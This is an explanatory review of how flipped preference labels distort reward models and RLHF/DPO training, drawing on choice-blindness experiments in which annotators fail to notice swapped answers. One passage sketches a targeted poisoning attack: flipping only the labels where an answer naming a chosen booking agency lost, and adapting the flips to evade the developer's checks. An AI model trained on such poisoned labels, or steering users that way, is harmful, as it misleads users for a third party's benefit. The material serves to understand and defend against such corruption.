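# Corrupted preference feedback and its effect on reward models

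## How preference labels train a model, and what can go wrong with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about its answers. A paid annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one, though another language model often does this job now. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to adjust the model so that it writes more answers like the preferred ones.

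Preference feedback is corrupted when the training data records the wrong choice, such as listing the second answer as the winner when the annotator preferred the first. An annotator can misclick, a program can misread a score, or someone can alter the file on purpose. Training then pushes the model towards the answer the annotator rejected. How much harm this does depends on how training uses a label to change the model.

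### From a click to a score

Suppose a user writes, "My flight has just been cancelled. What should I do first?" Answer A tells the user in two sentences to rebook in the airline's app while queueing at the desk. Answer B opens with sympathy, then gives six options with a paragraph on each. The annotator reads both and clicks on A.

Comparison interfaces differ in what they let annotators record. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes several designs. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the comparison to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer before training, so the label is the same whether an annotator found A slightly better or far better.

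Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Labels are comparisons and scores are numbers, and the usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

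Here r(A) is the score of answer A for this prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 3.1 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 2.2 and the probability of preferring A is 90%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change that probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training runs this backwards, from recorded choices to scores. The standard loss, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write it, is the average over all pairs of

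−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. For the flight pair, the margin is 2.2, so the loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.1. If the two answers are swapped in the file, the margin becomes −2.2, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 10%, and the loss rises to 2.3. Each training step moves the margin in proportion to one minus the probability of the recorded choice. That weight is 0.1 for the correct label and 0.9 for the flipped one, so at this margin the flipped label moves the margin nine times as far, in the opposite direction. The ratio is e raised to the original margin, so it is only about 1.6 at a margin of 0.5 and increases with the margin. The loss is the same whether a surprising label is an error or a real choice.

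There is often no second label to check the first against. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the standard pipeline uses a single annotation per pair because it treats judgements from different annotators and settings as interchangeable.

### From scores to the trained model

In RLHF, the language model under training, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the policy's average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of a reference model (the same model before this stage). A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. Annotators never see most of these answers, so their labels affect the scores only through the patterns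 the reward model has learned. If enough flipped labels have trained it to score six options above two sentences, it will also reward padding in answers about recipes and tax returns.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the policy's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels that term, and the difference, or margin, goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. With β set to 1, a margin of 2.2 means that the odds of the policy writing A rather than B are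 nine times what they were in the reference model. A flipped label pushes those odds down, and there is no intermediate model to inspect.

Under either method, a language model can choose the preferred answer. This judge receives the prompt and both answers and writes a verdict, which a program must then read and store. Sometimes the judge scores each answer separately and the program picks the one with the higher score. Lambert gives UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, as an example of pairs built from ratings. The judge can also be used during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia model, describes a "generative reward model", a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. During RLHF, it compares every pair of answers that the policy produces for a prompt.

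Training such a judge still requires labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia trains one by rewarding it when its ranking and helpfulness scores match those in preference datasets, including a collection of human votes from Chatbot Arena. If a label in those datasets were flipped, training would penalise the judge for a correct verdict.

### Where preference data enters training in 2026

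Where they can, developers avoid these problems by using a program to check answers, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can use the result directly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the software company JetBrains, describes a reinforcement-learning stage that relies entirely on such checks. The report's stated reason is that this avoids training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

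Preference data is still used for open-ended conversation, where no program can check whether an answer, such as advice about a cancelled flight, is any good. Nvidia documents this use best. Lambert calls its HelpSteer datasets the best examples of human preference data published with the collection method. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The team generated further pairs, for instance by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic prompt and labelling its response as the losing answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) described an "alignment teacher", a chat model trained mainly by RLHF. A judge compares its answers with a fixed answer from another open model, and the training mix includes newly collected preference data.

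A developer can also use preference labels without collecting any. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe built on open data, runs RLHF against a reward model that another team had already released. It uses prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but does not train on that dataset's labels. It still depends on the labels used to train the reward model, so errors in those labels carry over.

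The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic briefly mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection" and other tasks, but it doesn't specify whether those selections train a reward model, test a finished model or serve some other purpose. Google lists "human-preference data" in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, both in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure made for the European Union, and in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the same EU form, mentions user interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and data that OpenAI and its vendors created, but no preference labels. The form has no question about them, so the omission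 is weak evidence about whether OpenAI used them. Neither Google's summary nor OpenAI's gives the number of labels or describes who made them, so an outsider could not estimate how many are wrong.

### What counts as corruption

A preference label is corrupted when the label used in training differs from the judgement the annotator made. If the annotator judged A better but the file records B as the preferred answer, the label has been flipped, whatever the cause. Xu and colleagues describe two stages. The annotator first labels the pair according to a real intention, and then something external may flip the label. An unwise judgement, or one the annotator would not repeat next week, is not corruption if the file records it correctly. This distinguishes corruption from other problems that are often called noisy labels.

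One of these is honest disagreement. A second annotator, who was once stranded overnight with two small children, reads the same answers and picks B, because sympathy and a list of options are what would have helped. The dataset now has one label for each answer, and both are accurate. A reward model fitted to the two will learn a margin near zero for this pair, which is a fair average of the two people but hides their disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add a complication, which in this case is that the two annotators may want the same things from a travel assistant and only interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Fixing that would require clearer instructions rather than different labels.

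A third annotator has no view about travel advice and still has forty pairs to compare. This person picks A because it is shorter, and might pick B tomorrow. Psychologists call this a constructed preference if the person assembles a judgement on the spot from whatever seems relevant, or a non-attitude if no opinion lies behind the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations are of these two kinds, but they do not treat every unstable choice as worthless. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference (a score difference of about 1.1 in Bradley-Terry terms). The label may carry little information, but it is not corrupted, because it records the choice the annotator made.

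Some annotators always prefer the longer answer. Their labels record their choices accurately, and they would make the same choices a month later, but the labels may still teach the policy to pad its answers. Lambert warns that systematic biases of this sort pass directly from the data into the model. Because such a label already matches the annotator's judgement, anyone who "corrects" it is replacing that judgement with their own.

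These cases can look identical in the dataset. A record of "B preferred" could be the first annotator's flipped label, the stranded parent's sincere choice, the third annotator's choice on another day, or the choice of the annotator who habitually favors longer answers. To establish that a label was corrupted, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a log of the original click or a written reason that plainly describes the other answer.

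The definition also fits some cases poorly. Xu and colleagues count distraction among the external causes of flips. That fits an annotator who decides on A and then hits the wrong button. It fits less well if the annotator skims, misreads A and sincerely prefers B, because the label then accurately records a poor judgement. Another difficult case is choice blindness, the failure to report that one's choice has been replaced by the option one rejected. Suppose an annotator picks A, the next page presents B as the pick, and the annotator goes along with it. The judgement that counts is the one made with both answers in view, so a label for B is corrupt even if the annotator now defends it, because the swap caused any change of mind. In the pairs that the Nemotron-Cascade team manufactured, no one chose between the answers, so if the off-topic prompt happens to produce the better one, the label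 is wrong without having been flipped.

### Random, pair-dependent and adversarial flips

The flip rate is the share of labels in a dataset that are flipped. Two datasets with the same flip rate can differ greatly in quality, depending on what caused the flips.

Most of the earlier work that Xu and colleagues review assumes random flips: every label has the same chance ε of turning round, whatever the answers contain. If p is the true chance that a chooser prefers A, the chance that the file has A as the winner is

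(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If one label in five flips for the flight pair, where p is 90%, the recorded preference for A falls to 74%. A reward model that fits the data perfectly then learns a score difference of about 1.05 instead of 2.2. The difference is about half as large, but A still scores higher, as it does for any ε below one half. Repeated labeling also helps. If three annotators all judge A better and each label flips independently one time in five, the majority label is wrong only about 10% of the time.

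Xu and colleagues consider a fixed rate unrealistic, because annotators surely make more mistakes when answers are long or hard to follow. They let ε vary from pair to pair and estimate it from the lengths of the answers, how well a language model predicts their wording, and the reward margin. (The corrected loss they build on this estimate is covered with the remedies.) If labels flip often for near ties and rarely for clear cases, the dataset loses much of its information about weak preferences but keeps most of it about strong ones. For example, a pair with a true preference of 55% and a flip chance of 40% ends up at 51%, close to an even split, while a 90% pair with a flip chance of 2% stays at 88%.

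Flipped labels do more damage when the flips are mostly in one direction. For example, a faulty page might sometimes store the longer answer regardless of which one the annotator clicked. If 70% of annotators choose the short answer A and the fault changes 40% of those choices to the longer answer B, only 42% of the labels favour A, and the majority is reversed. The fault has flipped 28% of all labels. Random flips at the same rate would have left A ahead with 59%.

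An adversary chooses which labels to flip in order to produce a particular result. Someone who wants the model to steer travellers to a particular booking agency can search the dataset for pairs in which the answer naming that agency lost, and flip only those labels. Every pair that mentions the agency then favours it, even though the overall flip rate might be a fraction of a percent. Xu and colleagues list malicious alteration as a source of noise and model it in the same way as fatigue and distraction. But unlike a tired annotator, an attacker can adapt to the developer's defences. An attacker who knows that the developer looks for errors among long answers and near ties can flip short, clear pairs instead.

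## Choice blindness in people: faces, surveys and votes

Showing annotators their recorded choices and asking them to confirm or explain them can guard against flipped labels, but only if people object when the record is wrong. Since 2005, psychologists have tested whether people do object, mostly with photographs and opinion surveys. In a large share of cases they don't, and many give reasons for preferring the option they had rejected. Researchers still dispute whether these people miss the change or notice it and keep quiet.

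### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 people they were in a study of facial attractiveness. Each participant saw 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After six of these choices, the experimenter asked them to explain why they had chosen that face.

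In three of those six, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the participant received the wrong photograph. The experimenter held up two cards, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve. About two seconds later the participant picked up a photograph of the rejected face and began to explain the choice.

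Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others could take as long as they liked. There were two sets of faces, and the faces in one were more alike than those in the other (independent raters put their average similarity at 5.7 and 3.4 on a ten-point scale). Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. Excluding them left 118 participants and 354 swaps.

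Participants reacted to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, as they happened. Any sign of noticing counted, including a remark that something had gone wrong. Unlimited time raised the rate, but only to 27% even when the faces were dissimilar. Across all conditions, the similarity of the faces made no difference to the rate.

The researchers then interviewed every participant. They began with open questions about the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd, and ended by revealing the trick and asking whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Anyone who said yes could go through the photographs and pick out the ones they thought had been swapped. Correct picks counted as detections even if the participant also picked unswapped photographs. Including these picks, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps.

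The "87% undetected" quoted in later work is the share of swaps that drew no reaction on the spot. The share that no measure picked up is at least 74%. A new experiment that counts only immediate remarks should be compared with the 87%, and one that also counts answers to later questions should be compared with the 74%. Comparing the second kind with the 87% would make its participants look 13 points more observant than the original ones even if both groups had behaved identically. Both figures are shares of swaps, not people. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) mistakenly gives the remaining 26% as a share of participants. The 2005 supplement also contains an unrelated 87%, which is the share of people in earlier computer trials who believed they would have noticed a swap.

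Even 26% overstates how often an unsuspecting person objects, because someone who catches one swap starts checking for others. The rate fell significantly when Johansson and colleagues discarded every trial after a participant's first detection. They had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Participants had explained both real choices and swapped ones, where they were defending a face they had rejected, so the researchers could compare the two. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Explanations after a swap were about as long as the others, and participants were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say. They did question their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of explanations.

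Psychologists call a sincerely offered but invented reason a confabulation. Johansson and colleagues sorted the explanations that followed a swap into eight classes, running roughly from invented to true:

- specific confabulations, which name a feature that only the substituted face has, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman
- detailed confabulations, which are unusually rich in description
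- emotional confabulations, such as "I simply love this girl"
- simple explanations, such as a nice face, which would fit either photograph
- relational explanations, which are also too general to tie to one face
- uncertain answers, such as "I don't know"
- dynamic reports, in which participants reflect on their own choice
- original-choice reports, which fit only the face the participant had really picked, such as praise for a smile while holding the photograph of a solemn woman

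Only the specific confabulations and the original-choice reports are unambiguous, and the researchers placed an explanation in either class only when all raters agreed. The original-choice reports show that some people still gave their real reason while accepting the wrong photograph. A written reason of that kind could expose a flipped label, but a specific confabulation would look like good evidence for the wrong label.

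### Moral opinions and votes

People also miss switches when choosing food, not only in quick, low-stakes choices between faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and switched the jam or tea that shoppers had just said they preferred. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

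Opinions should be harder to swap, since people may have held them for years. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. Some of the statements were on a slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, exposing reversed versions of the same statements. A participant who had rated the statement that surveillance "ought to be forbidden" now saw "ought to be permitted" next to the unchanged rating. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three ratings, two of them now attached to reversed statements, and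 summed up each position aloud to make clear what the rating meant.

Participants objected to 41% of the reversals immediately, and to 47% including those they pointed out afterwards. Those who objected assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Raters who had not seen the original answers then judged the explanations, and by their unanimous judgment 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. The accepted reversals were large, shifting answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

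Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, applied the method to voters in Sweden's 2010 general election. They asked 160 voters to mark their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left and right coalitions, and then to rate 12 campaign issues. For 113 of the voters, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the voter's own. The other 47 were the control group.

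The voters with altered sheets explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them, and 47% of these voters corrected none. The experimenter then tallied the answers with each voter, using a colour-coded template, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. When asked again how they would vote, their answers had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, compared with 1.7 millimetres towards the true total in the control group.

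The researchers concluded that 48% of the voters were willing to consider changing coalition, but only 10% switched sides. A further 19% went from a clear preference to undecided, and 6% went from undecided to a clear preference. The remaining 12% were undecided before and after, so the procedure may not have affected them. The share of voters who switched sides or became undecided is closer to 29%, which is still large for a procedure that took a few minutes.

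That result did not replicate in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the questionnaire for the country's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, trained magicians posing as researchers ran the face-to-face version with 56 people. Participants noticed only 40% of the altered answers they had to explain, but nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other one. Some said they could never vote for the other party, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about. If one in ten had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, the chance of seeing no switches among about fifty people would be roughly half a percent, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the difference. Argentina's bitter divide over its outgoing government may be a better explanation, though neither experiment tested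 that.

Rieznik and colleagues also ran the survey online, where 3,106 people finished it. The site showed each person four of their answers again, and for most participants it had moved two of these to the other side of the midpoint. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and said whether they wanted to change it. They let 55% of the altered answers stand. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered ones, so a few of the apparent detections were probably just second thoughts. Voting intentions changed for 5% of the participants whose answers were altered and 3.9% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attempt to sway voters was cruder than in Sweden, because participants had no tally to check and were simply told that an algorithm had placed them closer to the other candidate.

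When people let an altered answer stand, their average confidence in it was 74.2 out of 100, against 80.4 for unaltered answers of similar strength. The researchers attribute this to an unconscious process that registers the mismatch. But confidence would also drop if some people had noticed that the answer looked wrong and not said so, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

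### Does an accepted swap change what people like?

If annotators came to prefer an answer they were wrongly credited with choosing, one flipped label could also affect their later labels. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used the card trick to test for this kind of preference change in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, and found that people's later ratings and choices shifted towards the face they had been handed. Taya and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the design. Participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first, immediately after the swap, so a habit of giving the first face a higher number would have produced the same result. A later round of ratings used a random order, but participants could have repeated their earlier ratings.

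Their own experiment avoided the problem. The researchers showed 32 people in Singapore 20 pairs of faces on a computer and swapped five of their choices. About six minutes later, participants rated every face separately in random order. After standardising the ratings, the researchers subtracted the rejected face's score from the chosen one's. The average gap was 0.68 when participants had chosen without explaining why, 0.91 when they had explained a real choice and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. Giving reasons seems to have strengthened the original preference when the choice was real and weakened it when the choice had been swapped.

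The gap stayed positive, however, so on average people still preferred the face they had originally picked. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. About two weeks later, 25 of the participants rated the faces again, and the three gaps had converged at around 0.55. By then everyone had been told about the swaps, which may have undone the effect, rather than time.

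Political attitudes may shift for longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people who accepted altered answers shifted their attitudes towards those answers, and the shift was still there a week later. A follow-up suggests that such shifts don't always spread to related opinions. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked 122 people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, and secretly moved many of the ratings towards the middle for 69 of them. Those 69 corrected only 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94% of them explained why they were so open-minded. Yet they then rated the two candidates' competence as far apart as the control group did. There is fairly good evidence that people modestly change a particular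 opinion they have just defended, but the evidence that their wider loyalties change rests mainly on the Swedish election study, and the Argentine result counts against it.

### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Every detection rate so far depends on what people chose to mention. The Lund University researchers behind most of these experiments thought it unlikely that participants were hiding what they knew. In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues argued that participants could correct an answer easily and without embarrassment, because anyone can tick the wrong box. Participants also seemed truly surprised when they learned of the trick. In the face experiment, 84% of the participants who had caught no swaps believed they would have noticed one.

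Other results fit that account less well. Participants in Singapore reported only 17% of swaps at the time. The researchers later told them, falsely, that only one of two groups had seen swapped faces, and 81% said they were in that group, compared with about half expected from guessing. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports a similar gap. Adolescents mentioned roughly 10% of the swaps immediately and about 56% when questioned later.

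*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this gap. In the first, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs on a screen and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. In 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then showed the photograph they had not picked for five seconds. An eye tracker measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise, before the participant explained the choice aloud. The researchers had not told participants to watch for errors. At the end, they disclosed that some photographs had been swapped and gave participants a shuffled sheet of all 30 pairs to mark the ones they thought were affected.

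Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the trials. On the sheet, they correctly marked 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and they wrongly marked fewer than one pair each on average. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them. Ten people reported no swaps during the trials, but they recognised as many afterwards as the rest did. Nine of the ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Those who had reported only some swaps usually said they had not reported the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

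Eight of the ten silent participants also said that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. One was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, then calmly justified both pictures. This weakens part of the earlier research, because someone who fluently defends the wrong option may have noticed the swap.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the 2005 study had, and the results were much less clear. The 23 participants reported about 60% of the swaps, but later recognised only 29% of those they had not reported. They also wrongly marked nearly two pairs each as swapped. Their pupils again widened after swaps, including those they neither reported nor recognised.

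The figure for faces is low partly because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Participants recognised only 53% of the swaps they had pointed out aloud, so the sheet missed about half of the swaps they had certainly noticed. They also wrongly marked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. If silently noticed swaps were as memorable as reported ones, then after correcting for false marks, the 29% would mean that participants had noticed roughly 47% of the swaps they let pass. Grassi and colleagues pool both experiments and put the share at 65.5%, but that figure doesn't describe either photographs or faces alone.

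Recognising a swap on a sheet afterwards also doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time. They may remember choosing a picture of a lighthouse and explaining a picture of a harbour, but connect the two only on hearing that the computer had swapped some pictures. An earlier experiment shows that people can miss a change and still remember their original judgement. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were, then showed them three of their ratings shifted by three points. Participants caught 40.5% of the changes. When told that some ratings had been altered, they gave the exact original number for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of those they had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered number less than 3% of the time. Forgetting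 therefore cannot be the whole explanation for choice blindness.

The pupil measurements come from the right moment, but they show only that something about the picture was unexpected, not that the person knew why. Pärnamets and colleagues saw pupils widen after unreported swaps in 2023. Grassi and colleagues report that Pärnamets's team attributed the widening to mental effort without awareness.

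The best evidence that people noticed swaps without reporting them at the time comes from what they said before the researchers revealed the swaps. In the photograph experiment, the researchers asked the 41 participants whether they had noticed anything special. Thirty mentioned pictures they had not chosen, four did not, and seven had no recorded answer. Three of the four had already reported swaps during the trials. In the experiment with faces, 11 of 20 participants mentioned the swaps before the reveal. Many people had clearly noticed at least some swaps, but a general remark at the end does not establish that they noticed each one.

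These proportions can't be applied directly to the 2005 study. Johansson and colleagues also asked open questions before revealing the trick, and those questions turned up only one extra detection. Their participants went through three swaps instead of eight and held a physical card that seemed to be the one they had chosen. Noticing a swap without reporting it probably explains much of the apparent blindness on a screen with distinct pictures and less of it with the cards, unless participants also kept quiet out of politeness during the interview.

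A preference label is wrong whether the annotator notices the error and assumes it is part of the job or never notices it, but the remedies differ. A button for reporting mistakes might help in the first case but not in the second.

### Similarity, confidence and trust

Similar options make swaps easier to miss in some experiments but not in others. Similarity made no overall difference in the 2005 study. For the faces that Grassi and colleagues used, the odds of reporting a swap were about 70% lower when the two women had similar attractiveness ratings, but the corresponding comparison for photographs showed no clear effect. The results are hard to compare partly because researchers use "similarity" to mean different things. Two faces can look very different and still be equally attractive, so a person may notice the change and not care.

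Confidence in the particular choice predicts detection more consistently. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, each extra point on a nine-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of reporting a swap by about 1.5 for photographs and 1.7 for faces. In the moral survey, people with stronger ratings were more likely to object. Undetected swaps therefore tend to involve weak preferences, but survey participants still accepted 31% of the reversals when their original rating was at the end of the scale, where the reversal turned complete agreement into complete disagreement.

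Confidence in the specific choice matters more than general conviction for correcting reversals. In the moral survey, people who said they held strong moral views corrected no more reversals than others did, and Hall and colleagues found the same for politically engaged voters in Sweden. Grassi and colleagues also tested a financial incentive. They told half of their photograph group that correct choices would improve their chances in a prize draw, but the rate of reporting did not change significantly.

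Participants who trust the procedure may doubt their own memory before they doubt the card in their hand, and those who do suspect something may not want to accuse the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues make both arguments but tested neither. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic in food and drink, states that the face trick works better with a live experimenter than on a screen. The detection rates support this only weakly. In the computer trials that preceded the 2005 experiment, participants caught between 19% and 37% of swaps, a range that includes the 26% for the live version. Rieznik and colleagues found 40% detection in the street and 45% online, using different measures. The high detection rates in Tübingen, where Grassi's team worked, may be due more to repetition. Only 10 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment reported the first swap, and reports became more frequent as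 the swaps continued.

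## Annotators shown the answer they had rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu applied the choice blindness experiment to preference labeling. Fifty workers from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed the worker the rejected answer, presented it as the worker's pick and asked why it was better. Workers pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%.

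This is good evidence that annotators seldom object when shown a wrong record of their choice. It is much weaker evidence about how many labels in real datasets are wrong, because the annotators made their true choices before the site showed them the wrong answer.

### Twenty comparisons, four swaps

Wu took 300 pairs of answers, each 50 to 500 characters long, from the test portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. To remove pairs with nearly identical wording, Wu required the number of single-character edits needed to turn one answer into the other to exceed 10% of their length. Two 300-character answers could therefore stay in the set with little more than 30 edits between them. Most pairs probably differed far more than that, but some swaps may have been between close variants.

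The site described the job as "AI response evaluation". A worker read a conversation with two possible answers side by side and clicked on the better one. In half of the trials, a new page appeared after 0.8 seconds with only one of the answers, the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a box for a written reason. The page did not show whether this answer had been A or B. Workers could not paste text into the box, and the site checked that each reason was long enough, varied enough and in English. Each worker wrote ten reasons, six for answers they had chosen and four for answers they had rejected.

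Two language models separately read the 200 reasons that workers gave after a swap. They counted a detection only when the worker explicitly said the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, as in "This is not the answer I selected". Criticism of the answer's quality did not count. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.8% to 13.8% for the detection rate, which includes the 13% of swaps that drew an immediate reaction in the 2005 face experiment. Thirty-nine of the 50 workers caught none of their four swaps.

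That interval is a little too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, although 11 people made all 18 detections. Allowing for differences between workers would raise the upper end to roughly 15% to 17%, which is still low. Wu also reports a large effect size (Cohen's h of 0.96), the value obtained by comparing 91% undetected with 50%. There was no reason to expect workers to report half of the swaps, so the effect size adds nothing to the detection rate.

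### Whose answer were they defending?

Wu then had language models compare each reason with both answers, to see which one the worker was describing.

| Class | Reasons | Share | What the worker wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 | 9.0% | An explicit statement that the page showed the wrong answer |
| Recalled | 69 | 34.5% | Details that fit the answer the worker had really chosen |
| Accepted | 42 | 21.0% | Details that fit the substituted answer |
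| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | Praise that could fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" |

One worker in the accepted class praised the substituted answer for "a clear list of steps", which the worker's real choice lacked. This resembles the specific confabulations in the face experiment. But the praise also accurately describes the text on the screen, and someone who had only slightly preferred the other answer could have written it sincerely.

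The recalled class is larger and fits the idea of blindness less well. One worker liked an answer because it gave "further details on what Columbus wanted to do", but those details were in the answer the worker had chosen, not the one shown. The worker may have written from memory without rereading, or may have noticed the wrong answer and explained the real choice anyway. In either case, the worker still held the original preference. Of the 111 reasons that raters could trace to one answer and that contained no objection, 62% fitted the original choice.

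The detection rate depends heavily on the coding rule. In their photograph and face experiments, Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a report of the swap if it clearly and explicitly referred to the original choice. If all of Wu's recalled reasons met that standard, the detection rate would rise from 9% to 43.5%. Some surely would not, since matching a detail is a looser test than an explicit reference, but the difference in coding rules could still account for much of the gap between Wu's 9% and the 56% to 60% in Grassi's experiments.

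Using language models as raters matters more for the four-way split than for the 9%. The sentence "this is not the answer I selected" is easy to spot, and the two raters agreed on every case, but it is harder to tell which of two similar answers a vague compliment refers to. Four models did the first round, and Wu checked all the results by hand and changed three. Three more models then re-examined the accepted class, and 13 reasons changed class. The other classes had no comparable second round, so the process was better at removing reasons wrongly counted as accepted than at finding accepted reasons that had been put in other classes. Wu says that human validation of a sample would increase confidence in the split.

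The workers also wrote 300 reasons for answers they had actually chosen. Coding those in the same way would give a baseline for how often ordinary reasons are generic or seem to describe the other answer. Without it, readers can't tell whether the generic reasons (35.5%) came from confusion about the swap or from the effort people usually put into a text box.

### Reasons to stay silent

Wu's page made objecting difficult because workers had to recognise the rejected answer from memory, with nothing beside it for comparison. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers on screen throughout. Wu also notes that requiring a reason could have increased detection by making workers read more closely, or reduced it by pressing them to write something regardless.

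The procedure as described also has no button for reporting a mistake, so workers apparently had to enter any complaint in the box meant for praise. The job was open only to people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work, and workers who depend on that rate may prefer to write the requested praise.

Whether people speak up also depends on how reliable they think the system is. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), using pairs of faces and a button labelled "I chose the other card". In their first experiment, with 77 students, a fake Windows error interrupted some sessions after the eighth pair. An actor playing a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting to lacking the skills. At the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the button,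 compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a control group that saw no error. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Their third experiment is closer to Wu's, because it ran online with 442 Prolific workers. A welcome message presented the research team as either experienced or inexperienced. Workers who read that the team was inexperienced reported more swaps, but the difference was clear only for the first swap. They also pressed the button slightly more often when nothing was wrong (3.9% of the time, compared with 2.4%). Annotators who are used to a faulty tool might therefore catch more errors than Wu's workers did, though with some false alarms. But the effect was small online, and in all three experiments even the most suspicious groups reported fewer than half of the swaps.

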